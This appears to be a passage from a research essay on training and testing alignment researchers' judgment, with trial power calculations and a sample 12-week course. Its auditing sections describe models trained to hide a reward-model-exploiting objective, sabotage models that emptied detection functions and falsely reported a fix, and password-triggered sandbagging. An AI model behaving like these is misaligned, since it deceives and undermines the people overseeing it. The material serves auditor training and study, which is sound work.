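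The test is also too expensive for most training programmes. An expert attempt cost about $9,100 on average, including pay, and the median expert worked for 67 hours. Giving one task to each of 152 people would cost about $1.4 million. Results varied greatly from task to task, so a single attempt would be weak evidence about any one person.

### Choosing among one's own experiments

TasteVal gives the Researcher a problem, while *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) looks at an earlier stage, when a researcher has read an interesting paper and must decide what to try next. Six AI models each read seven recent papers. For each paper, a model working alone or as a team proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each would pass a threshold it had set, and ranked the five. Another AI agent then tried to run every experiment, including those ranked last.

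Running all the proposed experiments gets around the problem Einhorn and Hogarth described, because the researcher also sees the results of the options they would have rejected. It was also cheap, costing about $15 on average for a model working alone to propose and run five experiments.

Three AI models acting as auditors judged 194 of the 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. The agents were less good at choosing among their ideas. Their top choice matched the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but taking the experiment they had written down first worked about as well. A similar test of people should include the same comparison, because a habit of writing down the best idea first could otherwise look like skill at choosing.

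The forecasts averaged a Brier score of 0.192 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.240 for always predicting the usual success rate. Forecasters can easily game these scores because they also set the threshold for passing. Someone who proposes five experiments that are certain to pass and gives each a 95% chance will score 0.0025. The two models that most often proposed unusual experiments also tended to set stricter tests. Their sound experiments passed 25% of the time, compared with 52% for two more conventional models. A training programme that rewarded passing would favour the conventional experiments.

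rTaste can't show whether human researchers would choose better, because AI models made all the judgments of quality and no people took part.

### Ratings and reputations

Asking experts to rate a trainee's plans is easier, but the ratings may not predict how the projects turn out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) took 43 research ideas that experts had rated, 19 written by people and 24 by an AI model. They randomly assigned the ideas to researchers, who spent about 100 hours carrying out each one. New reviewers then rated the finished projects without knowing who had proposed them.

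| Average overall rating out of 10 | Before the work | After the work | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas from people | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.16 |
| Ideas from the AI model | 5.4 | 3.4 | −0.09 |

The early ratings barely predicted which ideas would become good projects. There were few ideas of each kind, though, so the true correlation between early and later ratings for the human ideas could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The later ratings were also opinions, and other reviewers might have rated the projects differently.

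Before the work was done, reviewers often assumed that the method would succeed and gave credit for studies that were only promised. One AI-written plan included a study with native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer praised as a possible major contribution. The person who carried out the project replaced the speakers with an AI judge to save money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. A trainee could likewise raise their ratings by adding expensive studies that will never happen. Asking for a budget with each plan would help prevent this.

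Career success at least reflects finished work, and it is usually measured by citations. The LessWrong post *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* uses citations as a stand-in for skill at choosing research directions. But they take years to accumulate and depend heavily on how many other people work on the topic. A researcher who shows early on that a popular idea won't work may save the field a lot of time but get few citations.

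A quicker alternative is to check whether someone's proposals resemble what the field publishes next. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the literature as it stood in 2025 and compared their proposals with papers from 2026. The models reached only 18% of the human level at matching ideas. They often found the right topics but seldom the specific approaches that researchers later tried. Scoring proposals this way assumes the field's choices are correct, so it would penalise the ideas that Christian Szegedy's colleagues called useless and that became his best work.

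A randomised trial would remove some of these problems, because people with famous mentors or fashionable topics would be about equally common in both groups. But a course could still help its graduates' careers through references alone.

### Which judgments should people still train?

AI models already match or beat the experts in these studies at predicting the results of small experiments and at improving a result when there is a clear score. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Few people will keep up with that pace, so it makes little sense to spend hundreds of hours trying to outpredict the models. Some practice is still worthwhile, because researchers need to be able to tell plausible results from implausible ones to check the models' work.

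People still seem better than AI models at deciding whether a result is real. The strongest experts in TasteVal first measured how much the score varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. The habit of checking this variation is easy to teach and test, though AI developers could probably teach it to their models too.

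It is less clear that people are more original than AI models. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to compare 540 final solutions by AI models with the published literature. None contained a truly new component, and neither did the human experts' solutions.

The case for training judgment is strongest for the decisions that TasteVal leaves out, such as which problem to work on and what to measure. People still make most of these decisions. Kanke cites a 2026 assessment of four leading AI companies, which found no evidence that any of them relied on AI agents to set research agendas or budgets. People may not decide well, given how little alignment researchers agree about proposals, but better judgment is worth having as long as people have the final say. Alignment gives a further reason to train people's judgment, because an AI system with goals its developers didn't intend might steer them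 away from the research that would reveal those goals.

Training on one of these judgments may not help with the others. In a forum discussion of their test, Baig and colleagues distinguish taste in research that is easy to verify from taste in research that is hard to verify, and say it is unclear how well progress on one hard-to-verify test carries over to another. A trial of any training method should therefore use test questions as close as possible to the decisions the method is meant to improve.

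### Designing a trial

A fellowship that wants to know whether a 40-hour course improves its fellows' research judgment could randomly assign half of them to the course. The other half would be an active control group and spend 40 hours reading and discussing papers with the same mentors.

Three months after the course, everyone would answer questions about pairs of experiments they had never seen. For example, a question might describe two ways of detecting deception in a language model and ask which caught more lies. Coding agents could run each experiment several times beforehand, and the organisers would keep the results secret. The organisers should check that always picking the newer or more complicated method would score about 50%. They should also supervise the test, since participants could otherwise copy answers from an AI model.

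If the comparison group gets 55% right and the course raises this to 62%, the number of judgments each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% level, is

n = [(1.96 × √(2 × 0.585 × 0.415) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45 + 0.62 × 0.38)) / (0.62 − 0.55)]² ≈ 776

where 0.585 is the average of the two success rates. That is about 780 judgments per group.

If everyone answers 20 questions, 39 people per group might seem to be enough. But some people are better at this than others, so 20 answers from one person provide less information than one answer each from 20 people. Suppose the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.05, which would mean that people's true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The number of judgments then has to grow by a factor of

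1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

and 776 × 1.95 / 20 gives about 76 people per group. Longer tests reduce the number of people needed, but not by much.

| Questions per person | Hours of testing, at nine minutes each | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 113 |
| 20 | 3 | 76 |
| 40 | 6 | 58 |
| 100 | 15 | 47 |

Two groups of 76 make 152 people, more than a whole MATS cohort of about 120, so programmes would probably have to work together. If one in five participants skipped the final test, the organisers would need to recruit 95 per group. They could reduce the number needed by also testing everyone before the course, on 20 different questions, and adjusting for those scores. If people's underlying skill stays fairly stable, this would lower the requirement from 76 to about 56 per group.

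The organisers should also draw each person's questions at random from a few hundred. If everyone answers the same 20, the course may look effective only because it happened to cover a few of them.

A rise from 55% to 62% would be a good result for a short course. On a 20-question test it is about 0.45 standard deviations, in the middle of the range for the forecasting course described earlier. If the true benefit were only 0.27 standard deviations, as it was for newcomers to the forecasting tournament, the trial would need about 215 people per group.

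The trial could show whether the course works on average, but not which participants improved, because each person gives only 20 answers, far fewer than the 194 decisions calculated earlier.

These questions also wouldn't test how people choose their own projects. To get some evidence on that, the organisers could ask each participant to propose and rank five small experiments, have agents run all of them, and ask experts to judge the results without knowing who had taken the course. At the costs in rTaste, running the experiments for 152 people would cost a few thousand dollars. But each person would make only one first choice, so the trial could reliably detect only a large improvement. If people in the comparison group ranked their best experiment first 38% of the time, people in the trained group would have to do so about 61% of the time.

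Giving the test questions to the best available AI model would also be useful. If trained researchers get 62% right and the model gets 76%, the course has worked, but a researcher with that kind of question should still ask the model. The organisers could then show participants the model's answers and let them change their own, to find out whether trained researchers are better at noticing when the model is wrong.

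## Which designs would plausibly train alignment researchers?

A course worth testing in such a trial would have to cover several kinds of judgment, because practice at one may not help with the others. For example, a researcher who wants to test whether models behave differently when nobody appears to be watching has to choose that project over another, design the experiment and interpret the result. They may also have to work out whether a particular model has a flaw that ordinary testing misses. All of these judgments rest on a guess about which dangers future AI systems will bring.

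These five judgments differ greatly in how soon anyone can tell whether they were right. The ratings in the table show confidence that practice would improve each judgment at work, and they are inferred from medicine, forecasting and the other fields described earlier. No rating is high, because nobody seems to have trained alignment researchers in these ways and then tested them on new cases.

| Judgment | Where a trustworthy answer could come from | How soon | Practice that fits | Confidence | Main reason |
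|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing an experiment | Running it and the alternatives several times | Hours or days | Directing an AI agent that does the coding | Moderate | Results are real and frequent, but a year of scored practice did little for untrained forecasters |
| Interpreting a result | Repeat runs and later checks | Minutes, if someone has already done them | Real studies with the results hidden | Moderate | Similar practice on X-rays produced lasting gains on similar cases |
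| Finding a hidden flaw in a model | Whoever planted the flaw | Hours | Auditing games | Moderate for planted flaws, low for natural ones | The answer is certain, but natural flaws may look different |
| Choosing a project | Finished projects; until then, pilot experiments and experts' reasons | Years; days for the substitutes | Proposal reviews scored before and after discussion | Low | Experts barely agree, and rejected projects have no results |
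| Anticipating future risks | Events | Years, or never | Forecasts of early warning signs | Low | Nobody has shown that training on short-term questions improves long-term judgment |

Faster feedback on project choice is available, but its accuracy is doubtful. *TastyBench*, a test for AI models, uses how quickly papers gather citations, but cautions that this measure may be flawed.

### Real studies with the results hidden

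A set of studies with their results hidden would work like a bank of X-rays. The trainee reads what the researchers knew before running an experiment, gives a probability for the main result, and writes down what to check first if that result occurred. The trainee then sees the actual result, followed by whatever later checks found.

Suppose a team has trained a small classifier to detect lies from a language model's internal activity. The trainee gives a 70% chance that it will be right on more than 90% of new statements, and it gets 96% right. Asked what besides lie detection could explain the score, the trainee writes only that the test may have been too easy. The last page shows that accuracy fell to 58% when the team rephrased the statements, because most of the lies in the original set contained the word "not". The trainee forecast the score well but would have wrongly believed that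 the classifier could detect lies.

The set needs plenty of failures, which seldom appear in published papers. Kanke has released all 415 small experiments that AI agents proposed in rTaste, with the forecasts and outcomes. Only 37% of the predicted results occurred. The experiments are about language processing in general, so they would suit the early weeks of a course better than the later ones. AI models produced all the quality ratings, but a trainee can ignore those and use the recorded numbers.

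The same experiments show why interpreting a result takes more than checking whether it met its threshold. Four of them tested the idea that a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size, and the AI reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three had a preset threshold of a 5 percentage point difference and met it. The fourth had a preset threshold of 8 points and missed it. In the reviewers' opinion, half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave informative evidence, while a fifth of those that met it were inconclusive.

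Trainees could practise spotting weak methods on a larger collection of 1,099 research proposals, which Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Each proposal comes with the reviewers' scores for soundness. These scores are opinions, so they have the usual limits of an answer key based on expert judgment. A language model shouldn't replace the reviewers, because the 12 models tested were generally too optimistic about the proposals.

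Making new cases from scratch takes a lot of expert time. Wen and colleagues report that expert researchers spent an average of 103.4 hours carrying out each unpublished idea in their test. That is about 3,600 hours for 35 ideas, which yielded 33 usable questions.

Collecting failures that have already happened would take much less work. MATS fellows write research plans during the programme, usually before they have most of their results. If half of a cohort's 120 fellows each spent two hours describing what happened to one experiment they had planned, the programme would gain 60 cases for 120 hours of work. The plans would show what the fellows thought at the time, unaltered by hindsight. The programme should pick the experiment from each plan at random, or fellows will leave out the embarrassing ones.

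Each case should cover one experiment, since a whole project can fail for reasons unrelated to the idea. The last set of cases in the course should have roughly the success rate that trainees will see at work, to avoid the kind of distortion that a surplus of diseased patients causes in medical case banks.

### Searching for a flaw that somebody planted

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a particular flaw and others try to find it. In an influential game that Anthropic ran in 2025, four teams of researchers investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model exploited quirks in reward models, the automated scorers that AI companies use in training, and concealed that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a copy that anyone with suitable hardware can study (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

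A trainee who chats with the copy might see it write that "July has 31.0 days", then recommend documentaries after explaining photosynthesis. These harmless-looking habits have a common cause. The model was trained on invented documents claiming that reward models favour 52 such habits, and further training taught it to use them. The trainee has to infer this cause from a few odd habits, much as a doctor diagnoses a disease from symptoms. Asking the model directly rarely works, because the last stage of training brought its rate of confession close to zero.

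AI agents have played the original game too, and they made a mistake that trainees could usefully practise avoiding. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. A trainee working alone could guard against fixation by stopping every half hour to write down three possible explanations, a probability for each, and an observation that would count against the most likely one.

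A person can't play the same auditing game twice, so a course needs many models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. There are four versions of each behaviour, so a trainee could play at most 14 really different games, and someone who has read the paper already knows the possible answers. Organisers would have to plant some new flaws, at least for the final test.

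The four versions do allow training to start with easy cases. Models that learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations. An AI auditor using its best tool identified the behaviour in about 87% of attempts on the easier document-trained models, but the same tool helped much less with the others.

Choosing the tool is a judgment worth practising. In one set of document-trained models, the auditor never detected opposition to AI regulation through ordinary chat, but it did so 88% of the time with a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words.

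Sheshadri and colleagues also found that good evidence often didn't lead the auditor to the right answer. Sometimes it used a helpful tool only five or ten times before going back to chatting. It also followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour and took it for an ordinary quirk. A reviewer could tell from a trainee's log which of these had happened, and so whether the trainee missed the evidence and needs to search more widely, or saw it and needs to think harder about what would explain it.

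### Some of the models should be healthy

If every model in the course has a flaw, trainees will learn to suspect all of them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by mixing three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work with two benign ones. A researcher had two hours to review reports and transcripts from an automated auditor and estimate the probability that each model was a saboteur.

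In one transcript, a model had to repair a crashing program for detecting dangerous AI behaviour. It made the detection functions return empty lists and reported that the program was fixed. The researcher classified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence that each saboteur was guilty and less than 50% that each benign model was. The automated auditor's summary and average scores revealed only one saboteur. The researcher caught the other two by reading the individual transcripts with the most worrying scores, a habit trainees could learn.

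Probabilities make it possible to penalise false alarms. Suppose one trainee gives the three saboteurs a 97% chance of being guilty and the two benign models 40%. Another gives all five 97%. Their average Brier scores, on the scale from 0 to 1, are

careful trainee: (3 × 0.03² + 2 × 0.40²) / 5 ≈ 0.06

suspicious trainee: (3 × 0.03² + 2 × 0.97²) / 5 ≈ 0.38

The suspicious trainee caught every saboteur but would have scored better, at 0.24, by saying 60% for every model without reading anything.

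Designers can make healthy models confusing on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team trained five models, including some decoys, and added distractions such as overusing double negatives. The other team couldn't reliably find the sandbagging models by reading transcripts or asking the models to confess. FAR.AI, a research group that worked on the game, has made an app that lets anyone try to find them.

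### Why natural flaws may be different

Someone who gets good at these games may only have learned to recognise a model that has recently had unusual training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of models before and after such training. The differences revealed the subject of the training, even at the start of a text. These traces seem to arise because the training examples all share a subject, and mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces. A flaw that emerged from a company's ordinary training might not leave such obvious traces.

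Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes two models that show the same planted behaviour at similar rates but differ greatly in how well they can hold a conversation. A trainee could pick out the worse one from its clumsy replies without discovering anything about the flaw.

Organisers can make these shortcuts less useful by giving the benign models some harmless extra training. Treutlein and colleagues did this with one of their benign models, training it on documents based on the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow.

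It is harder to plant a flaw that is as poorly defined as a natural one. A planted flaw can usually be described in one sentence, because someone wrote it down before training began. A natural flaw might be several weak tendencies with different causes, and nobody can tell the auditor when they have found them all.

Natural flaws could be easier to find than planted ones in some respects. The AI Security Institute planted sandbagging by making models underperform unless the prompt contained a password. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons would probably have to think about when to do it, and that thinking might reveal the sandbagging.

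A course could therefore end its auditing practice with an older public model whose developer has published a list of unintended behaviours. The list will be incomplete, so a trainee who reports a behaviour not on it may be right, and an experienced auditor would have to check. The exercise can't be scored precisely, but it would show whether the trainee can work without knowing that there is a particular flaw to find.

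### More experiments in a week

If an AI agent writes and runs the code, as in TasteVal, a trainee can make more research decisions in the same time. The median experiment in rTaste took the agent 12 minutes. A trainee could describe two experiments before lunch, read the results in the afternoon and plan two more.

Before each run, the trainee should write down, perhaps on a short form, what result they expect, what they would conclude from the other possible results, and what would make them stop early. When Jaffe and Sherburn made one AI model keep thinking while its experiments ran, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning a run. Its compute multiplier was 1.38 times as high as before, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no change, and the model also searched the literature more widely. This is therefore only weak evidence that writing predictions helps.

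Some of the problems should leave the trainee to decide what to measure. An organiser might ask for a model that flatters users less and keep the scoring method secret. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from two AI models, both built their own tests in almost every run. The weaker model mostly took its test questions from its own training data, and these tests often predicted the hidden score poorly. The stronger model often looked for public data that resembled what the scorers would probably use. Alignment trainees would learn a lot from making the weaker model's mistake and then seeing the hidden score.

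Another exercise would train researchers to choose which experiments to fund on a limited budget. The trainee proposes five experiments and funds two, but the agent runs all five. At the end, the trainee also sees the results of the three they rejected.

The agent's code will sometimes be wrong. In rTaste, the auditors rejected 18% of the experiments that one AI model implemented and 3% of those that another implemented. A trainee who never looks at code could mistake a bug for a discovery, so organisers should occasionally plant a bug and see whether the trainee asks for the right check. Good problems also take time to build. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours on each of theirs and keep them secret, so a course would have to make its own.

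### Reviewing proposals and keeping the dissent

The best available exercise for learning to choose projects is probably a more careful version of the one Baig and colleagues used. Four people score the same proposals alone, discuss them in pairs and score them again. Reviewers in the original study averaged six minutes alone with each proposal and four minutes discussing it. That is very little time to judge a project planned to last four months, so trainees should have at least 20 minutes alone with each proposal.

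They should also say how sure they are. Discussion raised agreement only for judgments that reviewers held strongly. Agreement fell from 49% to 42% for moderate judgments and from 56% to 46% for weak ones. These drops could partly be chance, but there is little reason to make people discuss a choice until they agree if none of them feels sure of it.

In one recorded disagreement, a researcher wanted to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) leave detectable side effects, because she thought this was the simplest first step. Her partner found the idea unoriginal and preferred another. She softened her view a little, but neither changed their ranking. A trainer should save both researchers' reasons along with their scores, since the next group of trainees will learn more from the reasons than from an average score.

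The trainer's response should depend on the kind of disagreement. If someone misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier work, there is a right answer, and the trainer can grade against it. If two people predict different results, the coding agent may be able to test their predictions that week. If they disagree about how much a result would matter, the trainer should record both views and grade neither.

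Practice proposals are easy to get because an AI can write them. Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for the Anthropic Fellows Program without telling the selectors. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that they were AI-written. Baig and colleagues also suggest having people review proposals close to their own expertise, which should reduce arguments based on ignorance of the subject.

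### Forecasting and crisis exercises

The course would need little separate training in forecasting, because trainees would already give probabilities in all the other exercises. An hour at the start on comparison classes and scoring would be enough, given how much a similar lesson helped forecasters in the IARPA tournament.

Trainees could also forecast early signs of the risks they worry about. Someone who expects models to recognise safety tests could estimate how often mentions of being tested will appear in the written reasoning of a leading company's next model. They would learn from a wrong forecast that something in their picture of AI progress needs correcting, though an accurate forecast wouldn't show that they can foresee what will happen in 2040. Trainees could look further ahead by writing stories in which a safety method fails, as Paul Christiano does, but only colleagues can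 judge whether such stories are plausible.

Crisis exercises belong outside the scored part of the course. An AI company or a fellowship could run one for half a day to find gaps in its plans, but several weeks of them would do little to improve decisions about research.

### A sample 12-week course

Nobody has tried the course proposed below, and most of the reasons for its design come from other fields. Trainees answer before they see results, as chess players and radiology trainees do. Trainees return to each exercise after a gap, because spaced sessions worked better than one long session for students learning to read ECGs. The course takes 40 hours, as did the one in the trial outlined earlier.

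| Week | Exercise | Judgments to commit to | Hours | Source of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting lesson, then a supervised test on pairs of experiments | 20 predictions | 4 | None on the test |
| 2 | Six studies with hidden results | 6 forecasts, 6 first checks | 3 | Results and later checks |
| 3 | Four experiments on a set problem, coded by an agent | 4 designs, 4 forecasts | 3 | Repeated runs |
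| 4 | Auditing game with one easy flaw | 5 rounds of ranked explanations | 3 | Whoever planted the flaw; review of the log |
| 5 | Four project proposals | 4 scores before discussion, 4 after | 3 | Three other reviewers' scores and reasons |
| 6 | Six hidden-result studies, mostly failures | 6 forecasts, 6 first checks | 3 | Results and later checks |
| 7 | Four experiments towards a vague goal | 1 choice of measure, 4 designs, 4 forecasts | 4 | A hidden measure |
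| 8 | Auditing game with five models, some healthy | 5 probabilities | 3 | Whoever trained the models; debrief |
| 9 | Four more proposals, then a test of one disagreement | 8 scores, 1 forecast | 4 | Reviewers, then an experiment |
| 10 | Six hidden-result studies with a normal success rate | 6 forecasts, 6 first checks | 3 | Results and later checks |
| 11 | Five of the trainee's own experiments, two of them funded | 5 forecasts, 1 choice of which to fund | 4 | Results of all five |
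| 12 | A written choice of the trainee's next project | 1 choice, 5 forecasts for its first month | 3 | A mentor at once; results a month later |

A trainee would commit to 112 judgments. About 75 of them, not counting the opening test, the proposal scores and the final choice of project, have answers that come from experiments or a known flaw. Only one of the 112 is a real choice of project.

In week 2, for example, a trainee might spend 25 minutes on each of the six studies, then use the last half hour to compare with a partner what each of them failed to check. The trainee would write down one mistake to watch for and reread the note in week 6.

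The opening test needs supervision. When MATS tested applicants' research taste, the 24 people caught misusing AI tools averaged 64.2, while the top-rated group averaged 64.4. Scores on the test barely correlated (0.03) with applicants' scores for research and technical skills. That might mean that good coders don't necessarily have good judgment, or just that the test is noisy. Either way, a programme shouldn't excuse its strongest coders from the course.

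The 14 experiments per trainee would cost roughly $40 if they were as cheap as those in rTaste. The demand on the organisers' time is a bigger obstacle. They would need almost 100 hours to write up 18 studies at two hours each and build two experimental problems at 30 hours each, before anyone trains the models for the auditing games. Later groups could reuse most of this work, as long as earlier trainees didn't share the answers.

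### Would it train people to agree?

Trainees might learn what their reviewers like. When Baig and colleagues had AI models compare the proposals in their test, the experts tended to favour those that the models rated as more novel and harder to complete. The experts' choices were only weakly related to the models' ratings of importance. A trainee who picked up this pattern would match the experts more often but might propose exciting projects that two people can't finish.

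The course limits the danger by using reviewers' scores in only two of the 12 weeks and never marking a trainee down for an unusual preference. But the organisers also choose the hidden-result studies and the planted flaws, so their beliefs about what matters affect every week. If they all think one kind of deception is the main risk, trainees will get a lot of practice at finding it and none at noticing what the organisers overlooked.

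A trial could check for this by comparing the projects that trainees choose in week 12 with those chosen by the comparison group. If the trainees' projects are much more alike, the course may be doing harm even if test scores go up, because a field with few established answers needs some people to work on ideas that most of their colleagues dislike.

### Would it favour questions with quick answers?

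After three months of same-day results, trainees may feel that a project with no clear answer for two years is a bad project. Alignment researchers already have reasons to prefer work that produces results quickly, and the course could strengthen that preference. This seems the most serious objection, because the slower questions that researchers neglect may matter most.

Organisers could require one of the options in week 12 to be a project that can't give a clear result within a year, and have the trainee make the best case for it. They could also count how many people in each group of the trial go on to choose such projects. These measures might reveal a problem without fixing it. Because nobody knows how to score a question that no one else has thought of, the course would still give far more practice at answering questions than at finding them.

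Using the course's scores to make hiring or funding decisions would therefore be a mistake. Someone who is mediocre at predicting the results of small experiments may be very good at noticing when researchers are running the wrong experiments.

### Is it worth 40 hours?

Forty hours is about 2% of a working year of 1,900 hours. If the benefit lasts a year, the course makes up for the trainee's time by making the rest of that year's research a little over 2% more valuable. The real threshold may be higher, because people also learn by doing research, and the same 40 hours with a good mentor might have improved their judgment just as much. The trial outlined earlier would test whether the course does better than that, because its comparison group spends the same hours with the same mentors.

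The time is harder to spare in a fellowship, where 40 hours is a full week out of about 12 and fellows need a finished project to get their next job. A fellowship could shorten the course by using decisions that fellows have to make anyway. Before each of their own experiments, fellows could spend five minutes writing down the result they expect and what they will do if they are wrong. At ten experiments a week, that takes less than an hour.
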